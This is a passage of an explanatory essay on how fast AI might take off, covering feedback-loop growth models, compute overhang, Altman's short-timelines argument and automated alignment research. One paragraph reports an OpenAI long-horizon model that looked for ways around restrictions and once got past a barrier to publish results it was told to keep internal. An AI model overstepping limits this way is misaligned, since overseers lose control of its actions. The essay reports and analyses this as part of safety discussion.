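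A reanalysis of METR's data suggests the speed-up may be larger than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) accepts METR's exponential trend but drops the assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. It finds that for AI, 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so the doublings since then probably represent larger gains in ability.

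But most of this evidence concerns tasks that a computer can mark. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks instead at research tasks inside OpenAI. He finds that the length of task its models complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

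### When AI speeds up AI research

The usual explanation for why growth would accelerate is a feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. Curve-fitting cannot provide an explanation of this kind.

Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that A doubles when developers need only half the computing power to train a model of a given ability. With the number of human researchers and chips held fixed, a simple form of the feedback equation is

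dA/dt = r · A^ε

The left side is the progress made per year, r sets the initial pace, and ε is the percentage by which yearly progress rises when A rises by 1 percent. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of r·A^(ε−1). If ε is exactly 1, the growth rate never changes and A grows exponentially. Below 1, growth slows as A rises. Above 1, each gain raises the growth rate, and A grows hyperbolically. Starting from A = 1, the solution is then

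A = (1 − (ε − 1)·r·t)^(−1/(ε − 1))

which reaches infinity after 1/((ε − 1)·r) years. Here is what happens in three cases that all begin with r at 0.5, or growth of 50 percent a year:

| ε | Years until A = 2 | Years until A = 4 | Years until A = 8 | Years until infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.3 | never |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | never |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term self-sustaining acceleration for growth with ε above 1. They split ε into two routes by which better algorithms lead to further progress:

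ε = a + b·c

The term a is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The product b·c is the loop through AI, where c is how much capability rises with efficiency and b is how much research speeds up with capability. If a is 0.4, the loop must contribute more than 0.6 for the sum to exceed 1. Because the loop's steps multiply, weakness in any one of them weakens the whole loop.

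This also explains how past growth could be exponential without ε happening to equal 1. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. When research inputs grow exponentially, efficiency can too, even if ideas are getting harder to find. A decade of exponential growth may only reflect companies adding people and machines, so it is not evidence of a strong feedback loop.

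### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each ECI point must increase research effort by about 15 percent for the loop to run on its own. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so keeping the present pace requires tripling research effort each time efficiency triples. Epoch AI's data imply that tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points, so those seven points must together roughly triple research effort.

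The best available evidence suggests that a gain of seven ECI points would not double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's researchers later estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent per point, or about 83 percent over seven points. At that rate, progress would slow down without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

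The result depends on when the gain occurred, though. The calculation spreads it evenly over 16 points, but early coding assistants may have helped very little. If all of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each point added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. If the true gain over those eight points was only twofold, the figure drops back to 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the return per point is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

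METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Some close observers had expected a smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

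Still, the pace of progress can double once without continuing to rise, as the pace of work might in an office that replaces typewriters with computers. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant and that its fully autonomous contributions are still minor. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot verify the conclusion.

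### Why a feedback loop might stall

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any such loop could run for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, especially when it relies on hyperbolic growth. In one model by Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

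Thorstad points out that accelerating trends often slow down. A 1960 model extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's main reason to expect the same of AI is that good ideas become harder to find. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, held between 1971 and 2014 even though research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold. Companies made up for the fall with vastly more money and staff. Thorstad takes this as a warning, since they cannot increase spending like that forever. But the same history shows that growth can stay exponential for four decades while research productivity falls. If AI systems can do the research, the supply of researchers could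 grow much faster than it did in the chip industry.

Diminishing returns alone do not show that growth will level off. The feedback equation already includes them through a lower value of a, and a strong enough loop can outweigh them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) makes a related argument about the whole economy. An AI workforce can expand quickly, and the extra output can pay for more AI workers and more research. *The limits to explosive growth*, a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), replies that this result relies on new knowledge fully offsetting the diminishing returns from adding more workers and machines. Both positions depend on a quantity that nobody has measured for AI.

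Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could turn an explosion into a temporary growth spurt. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total needed falls only to 50.5 percent of the original. Another hundredfold improvement to the same step saves almost nothing.

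A capped speed-up could still be enormous for the people living through it. Research that went ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year, even if the bottleneck then stopped it from accelerating further. Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, and it is less reassuring about the next few years.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good objection to treating computing power as intelligence, but the effects of AI could still grow quickly, because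 a steady rise in a chess rating can take a program from losing to every grandmaster to beating them all.

Several inputs could become bottlenecks for AI research, including computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If every new idea needs a large test run, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Research judgment, sometimes called taste, could also be a bottleneck. It includes knowing which questions are worth pursuing, and models' failure to design a useful evaluation for METR suggests that humans still supply most of it.

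Data may also be slow to gather. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI must learn many jobs inside real organisations, where data arrives slowly and mistakes are expensive. A shopping agent that buys the wrong thing wastes money, whereas a bad report from a research assistant wastes only an hour. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra replies that models might learn general skills from code, games and simulations and then apply them to messier work. She also worries that companies will at first use AI almost entirely for AI research. People outside those companies would then see little change until very capable systems arrived, so the limit Narayanan describes would give them little warning.

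### Chips, power and money

If the feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining, growth depends on companies continuing to add computing power. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), breaks the recent growth in effective computing power (physical computing power adjusted for better algorithms) into three factors. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10.

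Investment is the factor most likely to run out. If annual spending started at a round $500 billion and grew 2.5-fold each year, it would pass $100 trillion within six years, which is close to the output of the entire world economy. AI companies' revenue about triples each year, but outside investors pay for most of their spending, so a loss of confidence could end the trend much sooner.

If investment stopped growing, hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective computing power by 4.5 each year. Its doubling time would lengthen from about 3.5 months to 5.5, a marked slowdown but far from a plateau. This assumes, however, that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without ever-larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements worked best, or only, at large scale. In an extreme version of their model, the available computing power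 limits how much better algorithms can help, so capability stops rising once computing power does.

Electricity supply and politics may limit growth before money does. Each new data centre needs electricity, land and permission to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data at Anthropic for the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding.

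More capable AI could also loosen the financial limit by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop and the research loop can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The economic loop is slower, because factories and power stations take years to build, and it requires AI to be useful well beyond the tasks that computers can grade.

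## Does starting sooner make the later growth slower?

If AI's growth depends on how fast developers can add computing power, a large reserve of it when AI reaches human level could make later growth faster. The best-known argument for an early start is that it would keep this reserve small.

Sam Altman made this argument in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. He argued that short timelines would make it easier for developers to coordinate and, by leaving a smaller compute overhang, would make a slow takeoff more likely.

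He still expected that developers would probably have to slow down together at critical moments, and suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. He also thought that even a takeoff that began slowly would probably be fast near the end.

Altman repeated the claim in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that OpenAI had "optimized the company" for a world with short timelines and a slow takeoff, and that a slow takeoff would be hard to get if timelines were long. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*, which transcribes part of the interview, says it is unclear why the two should go together, and asks why OpenAI did not wait two or three years between ChatGPT and GPT-4 if it wanted to give people time to adapt. Scott Alexander makes a similar complaint in Astral Codex Ten's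 *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, writing that a company that cared most about gradual change would release one system, wait until society had adapted to it, and only then release the next. AI can be released in small steps without moving quickly, so the case for speed has to rest on coordination and overhang.

### The argument step by step

Hadshar and Lintz, who wrote *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, break the argument into four premises, though neither of them fully accepts it:

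1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, because safety research and regulation have a better chance of keeping up.
2. A slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it.
4. People can get through an early, slow takeoff without catastrophe.

Whether an early start is safer can depend on small differences in how much it raises the chance of a slow takeoff. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent in any fast takeoff, 10 percent in an early, slow one and 5 percent in a late, slow one. If the chance of a slow takeoff is 60 percent with an early start and 40 percent with a late start, the total risk is 18 percent for starting early and 20 percent for starting late. But if the late start's chance of a slow takeoff is 50 percent, its risk falls to 17.5 percent, and waiting is safer. These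 numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

An early start must also cause the slower growth. AGI may need only larger versions of today's systems, in which case it might come both early and gradually. Short timelines and slow takeoff would then go together, but a company that hurried would not make AGI any easier to reach gradually.

On coordination, Hadshar and Lintz point out that in 2023 only a few developers were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most openly supported work on AI safety. There might be more frontier developers later, as commercial rewards grew, costs fell, slower developers caught up and staff left to found rivals. Building advanced AI also took so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it, though that might change. They concede that later developers could be more cautious than today's if understanding of the risk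 improves.

They also name several ways the supply of computing power could jump. Engineers could make a breakthrough in chip technology, investors could suddenly provide far more money, or a government could lift a ban on large training runs after years of hardware progress.

Alexander reconstructs a version of the overhang argument that depends on algorithms as well as chips. If researchers work hard on AI now, they will find most of the easy improvements, and further progress will require bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. If researchers do little, the easy improvements will still be there when AI becomes slightly smarter than people. It could then find them itself and become far smarter on the same hardware, perhaps without anyone noticing. Alexander doubts that this justifies hurrying, partly because the plan works only if the companies that rushed become cautious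 when caution is needed.

### A two-year freeze

Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year and developers normally use all of it. A law then freezes their use at today's level for two years, while chipmakers carry on as before. When the law lapses, developers take six months to bring all the accumulated chips into use.

| Years from now | Computing power in use, no freeze | Computing power in use, with freeze |
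|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |

In the half year after the freeze, use grows by 2.5 doublings. That is five doublings a year, or five times the normal rate. But use never exceeds what it would have been without the freeze.

Supporters of an early start can argue that it leaves more time between capability levels. Going from 2 units to 4 normally takes a year, but after the freeze it takes about ten weeks. If systems show the first warning signs at 2 units and are dangerous at 4, the freeze leaves people about ten weeks to respond instead of a year.

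Opponents can point out that with the freeze, developers reach 2 units after 2.2 years instead of one year, and 4 units after 2.4 years instead of two. The danger therefore arrives about five months later. Which consideration matters more depends on what people do with the extra time and how much they can learn before the dangerous systems exist.

The size of the jump depends on what continues during the freeze. If chipmakers lose customers and available computing power doubles only every two years, developers have 2 units available when the law lapses instead of 4. Catching up with that supply over the next six months then takes 1.5 doublings, three times the normal rate, and still leaves use at half of what it would have been without the freeze. The jump could also be larger than the table suggests. If the law stopped only the biggest training runs, researchers could keep improving their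 algorithms, and the first large system after the freeze would benefit from those improvements as well as from better chips.

The example supports the overhang argument much more strongly against a temporary halt than against steady but slower growth. If supply and use had both doubled every two years from the beginning, no reserve would have built up and every stage would have lasted twice as long.

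### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

Jumps of this kind seem to be rare. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), Heninger looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. He was looking for cases in which an outside event, such as a war or a ban, stopped progress while some important input kept improving, and progress then advanced rapidly.

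The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend after a pause. The Second World War halted progress in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get those engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they didn't quite return to the old trend before progress stopped again. Optical cables and particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by bursts of progress, but difficulties within the technology caused those delays.

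Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are uncommon. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talented people move to other fields while it lasts, and some never return. The input may also improve more slowly, because the banned technology was a major source of demand for it. Racing cars used almost none of the world's jet engines, but AI is a major market for advanced chips.

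A reader commenting on the AI Impacts article suggested that AI could differ from most technologies because its progress may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Most technologies are limited by the need for research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause.

Commenters discussing *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* on the forum LessWrong proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a better example. The treaties limited warships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly. One commenter estimated that its carrier strength grew more than eightfold during the war. Heninger found a possible overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He also came to distrust the data. Another commenter objected that the United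 States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would have had far fewer in peacetime even without the treaties.

The search is decent evidence against expecting an overhang by default, which is all Heninger claims. It is weaker evidence that an AI overhang would be harmless, because outside events have rarely stopped an important technology everywhere while its main input kept improving.

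### Two meanings of overhang

People in this debate use "compute overhang" in at least two ways, and a shorter timeline can shrink one kind while enlarging the other.

Some people use "overhang" to mean the room developers still have to scale up. In this sense, short timelines imply a large overhang, because AGI arrives before developers have pushed spending to its limit. Critics made this objection to Altman's claim in 2023, and it still has some force. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half. The world therefore had roughly seven to ten times as much AI computing power as OpenAI used. Most of it was already in use, including for work such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements,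 but a company with AGI might be able to outbid the companies using it.

Others mean the gap between the hardware the first AGI needs and the hardware a better design would need. Suppose the first AGI fills a large data centre, and AI then discovers a design that needs a thousandth as many chips. The same data centre could run a thousand copies. Some readers thought Altman meant something like this, and argued that after a ten-year delay, chips would be good enough to run AGI on a small cluster or even a laptop.

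That depends on how researchers spend the ten years before AGI. If they work on AI throughout, they may find most of the efficient designs before AGI arrives, leaving less for AI to discover. If they stop for nine years and then finish the job in one, AGI arrives on the same date but with much more left to improve. An early start slows later growth only if it adds research that would not otherwise happen before AGI. If it only means reaching AGI with cruder methods, it leaves more for AI to improve.

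### Altman's chip plans

In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Lovely argued that this would add to the overhang Altman had warned about a year earlier, and that more chips would bring AGI sooner and speed up takeoff once it began. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1 percent of it would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

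Some defenders of the plan answered that chips are dangerous only when they pile up unused. If developers use each new chip as soon as it leaves the factory, capability rises continuously and they can correct mistakes along the way. This is a reasonable point about sudden jumps, but continuous growth can still be fast. If the supply in the earlier example doubled every six months instead of every year, and developers always used all of it, there would be no overhang, but growth would be twice as fast.

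One defender made a very rough estimate that, with the investment, new chips would add the equivalent of more than 570 million workers a year, compared with about 3 million without it. The defender still counted this as a slow takeoff because it would not happen overnight, so calling a takeoff "slow" may provide little reassurance.

Another defence was that chips built for today's models might be unable to run a very different kind of AI, which would limit how far a new discovery could spread. A critic replied that chip factories can make more than one product, and that investors who had spent trillions would want them to make whatever sold best. Others thought the plan was mostly aspirational, and that any factories it produced would have been built anyway. If so, Altman would bear less responsibility for the chips, but that would not show that more chips make takeoff slower.

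Lovely's critics and supporters also debated two thought experiments. In one, the world makes a century of technological and economic progress overnight. AGI arrives tomorrow, but takeoff takes a single day. In the other, everyone hibernates for twenty years and then resumes where they left off. AGI arrives twenty years later, and takeoff is as fast as it would have been without the delay.

So an early start doesn't always lead to a slower takeoff, or a delay to a faster one. Anyone who wants an early start to slow takeoff has to identify a bottleneck that will hold AI back, then speed up only other things. If the bottleneck is chips, it makes sense to use existing chips fully and do more research on algorithms, but building chip factories faster defeats the purpose. Someone who supports building the factories faster would need to name a different bottleneck.

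If takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, there may be no bottleneck that a company can exploit. A commenter who raised this objection to Hadshar and Lintz still saw a case for speeding up. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, fast takeoff is possible and AI is hard to control, so humanity has a 1 percent chance of survival if companies do not accelerate and none if they do. In the other, overhangs matter and control is only tricky, so acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5 percent to 50 percent. Averaged across the two worlds, acceleration raises the chance from 3 percent to 25 percent.

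Nearly all of that gain comes from the assumed jump from 5 percent to 50. Suppose instead that acceleration cuts the chance of survival from 30 percent to 10 in the first world and raises it from 60 percent to 70 in the second. The average then falls from 45 percent to 40, so companies should not accelerate. The calculation helps organise the disagreement, but settling it requires evidence about how much overhangs matter.

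### What has happened since 2023

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because chips also improved, the company's computing power grew faster than its capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew about fourfold each year. The world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was heading towards $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world economic output.

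Developers have used up much of the slack that existed before ChatGPT, which gives some support to the case for an early start. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how the AI boom drew on a large graphics-chip industry, factories that could switch to new designs, and a huge supply of digital text. By the spring of 2026, demand for computing power had outrun supply, and the cost of renting four-year-old chips was rising. A developer that wanted a sudden tenfold increase in computing power would have struggled to find the chips.

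Growth may also slow once a few developers hold most of the world's AI computing power. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of it and expand a third faster than the total. They would have about 80 percent after five years and could then grow little faster than the world's supply. If that supply still tripled every year, their doubling time would lengthen only from 6 months to about 7.6. A larger slowdown would require the supply itself to grow more slowly, which could well happen because keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling spending every year, and very large projects take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of Meta's Hyperion data centre, which needs four to five years, and an estimate of about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory.

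But the boom also increased the supply of computing power. ChatGPT's success brought in revenue and investment, which paid for chips that chipmakers might otherwise have made years later or not at all. In the overhang argument, the supply grows independently of how quickly developers use it. Since 2023, however, faster use has made the supply grow faster, so an early start has used up spare computing power but also raised the speed at which AI can grow without it.

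The record on coordination is mixed. As Hadshar and Lintz feared, more companies have entered the field, and Second Thoughts counts hundreds of AI startups that have each raised at least $100 million. The companies close behind the leaders are no longer all Western, as Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba trail by roughly eight months. But Second Thoughts judged in May 2026 that only five companies had been able to spend enough to build a leading model, and that just two, OpenAI and Anthropic, were setting the pace. Two leaders should find it easier than twenty to agree to slow down, but with rivals eight months behind, they could do so only for a limited time without losing their lead.

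This competition grew during the early start that was meant to get ahead of it. Alexander observed in early 2023 that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had produced language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. If OpenAI's progress encouraged others to join the race, waiting might have kept the number of competitors small for longer. This is uncertain, because commercial interest in AI might have grown without ChatGPT.

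Altman has since changed his forecast. In February 2026 he said at an event in India that it was "going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought" because OpenAI's own AI was speeding up the company's research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*.

OpenAI said in September that it ran more experiments per researcher hour in mid-August than at any time since it began tracking the figure in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Some teams had stopped holding office hours to help colleagues with technical problems, because AI agents did much of that work. But people still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

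Altman's revision counts against the prediction that short timelines would bring a slow takeoff, since OpenAI followed the strategy and its chief executive now expects the opposite. It does not prove the original argument wrong, because a later start might have led to a still faster takeoff, and his remark is one executive's impression, not a measurement. The cause he gave also lies largely outside the overhang argument. Scarce chips limit how many experiments AI can run, but they do not stop it from finding better algorithms for the chips developers already have.

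## Is time spent with advanced systems worth more than time before them?

An early start takes away time that people could have spent preparing, so a slower takeoff is worthwhile only if the months it adds are more useful than the months lost. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the argument that they are, because a month with near-human systems teaches people more about safety than a month without them.

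One reason time with advanced systems may be worth more is that researchers can experiment on the systems themselves, so most of the useful safety work might happen during takeoff. Bostrom similarly assumes in his timing models that safety work speeds up once there is a finished system to study.

AI could also do some of the work. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out a plan to build an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. (Alignment means getting AI to act on the goals its developers intend.) Each generation would then help make the next one safe. This requires that the steps between generations are small, that AI assistants become useful before they become dangerous, and that alignment research is much easier to check than to do.

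Society and the law also adapt through exposure to AI. Governments tend to regulate in response to events, and they need time to draft and pass laws. People need practice using AI and coping with its bad effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* claims that first-hand experience with the company's tools has helped bring people into discussions about how to adopt AI.

### When the trade pays

Suppose an early start costs L months before takeoff, each worth v, and adds G months during takeoff, each worth w. The trade pays if

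L · v < G · w

which means that a takeoff month must be worth more than L/G earlier months.

Two readers of the essay guessed at these quantities. One estimated that a six-month pause now would take away about three months later, assuming that better algorithms and better chips contribute about equally to progress. The other thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research. If both are right and an earlier month is worth 1, skipping the pause loses six earlier months, worth 6, and gains three takeoff months, worth 30. The loss and gain would be equal if a takeoff month were worth only 2.

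The gain is less certain than the loss, because the three extra months appear only if hurrying slows takeoff. For the trade to be worthwhile, the chance of that has to be above 20 percent if a takeoff month is worth 10, or above 67 percent if it is worth 3.

The formula also treats months as interchangeable, which is wrong for some research. *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 essay, points out that results build on earlier results. A line of research that needs five years of successive steps can't be completed in three extra months, however good the available systems are.

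Waiting could make the takeoff months more productive. The essay cites an estimate that the technical AI safety community was growing by 28 percent a year. At that rate, 100 researchers would become 164 after two years. If takeoff began two years later and lasted eight months instead of twelve, the 164 researchers would do about 1,310 person-months of work during it, compared with 1,200 for the original 100 without the delay. But some of that growth may depend on AI progress, because students took more interest once AGI seemed near and there were concrete problems to work on.

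### What gradual release teaches

OpenAI applies the value-of-time argument through a policy it calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, learns from how people use it, and improves its safeguards before releasing the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI explains the policy by looking back at GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse.

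On this account, OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, so the launch already followed the present policy. He said none of the caution came from expecting a sudden leap. He worried that the new account would make people demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back.

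Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports gradual release for current models but doubts that past success will carry over to models of a new kind. He argues that some models differ enough from earlier ones that the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He names GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible past examples, and expects the most important ones to come later. GPT-2's harmlessness is therefore weak evidence about those later models. Mowshowitz takes GPT-2 to show that a staged release let OpenAI find out what the model would do, which nobody knew beforehand, while it could still withdraw it. He thinks gradual release is a good policy only if the developer uses it partly to decide when to stop.

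OpenAI accepts some of this, describing lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The disagreement is mostly about how large the next change will be, which nobody can infer from the previous changes. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that gradual release works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly, and that OpenAI's systems might not meet that condition.

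Mowshowitz also distinguishes open models, which anyone can download and run, from closed ones, which leave the developer with better options if something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company needed such options, after it gave some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. It once spent an hour getting past a barrier so that it could publish results it had been told to share only inside the company.

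OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards. No amount of work with the earlier models would have revealed the problem, because they stopped too soon. But staff found the problem without a public release, so the episode supports studying advanced systems more than releasing them early.

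### Spending time that others need

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that developers "burn timeline" even when they release harmless chatbots, because each advance brings dangerous AI closer. In the forecasts he cites, the expected date of superintelligence moved from 2043 to 2031, which left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. He suspected the forecasters overreacted, but developers still make the decisions that leave alignment researchers with less time.

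The alignment researchers he spoke to said existing systems already kept them fully occupied. They might do better work on more advanced models, but they would rather understand the current ones before the next ones arrived. One told him the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

This is a serious problem for the exchange condition, because the value of an earlier month is not fixed. It was low when researchers had only theory to work with, and it rose as soon as they had systems worth studying. *Are short timelines actually bad?* makes the same point, noting that models at the level of GPT-3 were already good enough for experiments on deception, and that researchers studying how models work internally were learning from models small enough to run on a laptop.

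The essay concludes that takeoff had already begun by 2023, so anyone who wanted a slow takeoff should have slowed down then. Its author would have slowed AI progress at that time, was unsure about stopping it for five years, and would probably not have prevented the founding of OpenAI. These views are consistent, because it can be sensible to hurry toward the first useful systems and stop hurrying once they exist. A commenter added that slowing down just before the greatest danger is worth much more than slowing down earlier, so it also matters which part of takeoff an early start would lengthen.

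### Can AI help make its successors safe?

The best recent evidence for using one generation of AI to align the next comes from Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten known faults in small AI models, such as deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on three to five safety tests. The agents shared their results and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

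They could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one. The evaluation also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the model's original performance and a perfect result.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. On deception, they averaged 85 percent, compared with 20 percent for methods from six experienced human researchers. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

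The comparison with people overstates the agents' advantage. The 28 researchers in the study had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, and the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

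In a smaller trial, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus that Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is close to what the plan to use each generation of models to align the next requires, but the trial covered only ten faults that people already knew how to measure.

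These results make a month of takeoff more valuable for safety research, since much weaker models could not have done this work. But the same AI also speeds up capability research, which leaves fewer such months, so the net effect depends on which kind of research speeds up more. Suppose a stage of takeoff would last twelve months without AI help. If AI makes both kinds of research four times faster, the stage lasts three months and safety researchers still get twelve months' worth of work done. If capability research becomes four times faster but safety research only twice as fast, safety researchers get six months' worth done.

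Chen and colleagues worry that it will be capability research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. But more serious faults might show up only when a model works for days, and researchers might need many such runs to tell whether a fix had worked.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) concerns research that has no reliable test. For instance, someone has to decide how much an honesty test reveals about a system too dangerous to try out in earnest, and to combine many imperfect studies into an overall judgment. Ten independent studies that each had a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model would all miss it once in ten billion cases. If all ten relied on the same mistaken assumption, the chance that they all miss it could still be 10 percent. AI systems doing this research are more likely to make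 the same mistakes if they share training. And because developers train them to win human approval, the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that human reviewers overlook.

### What OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face incident

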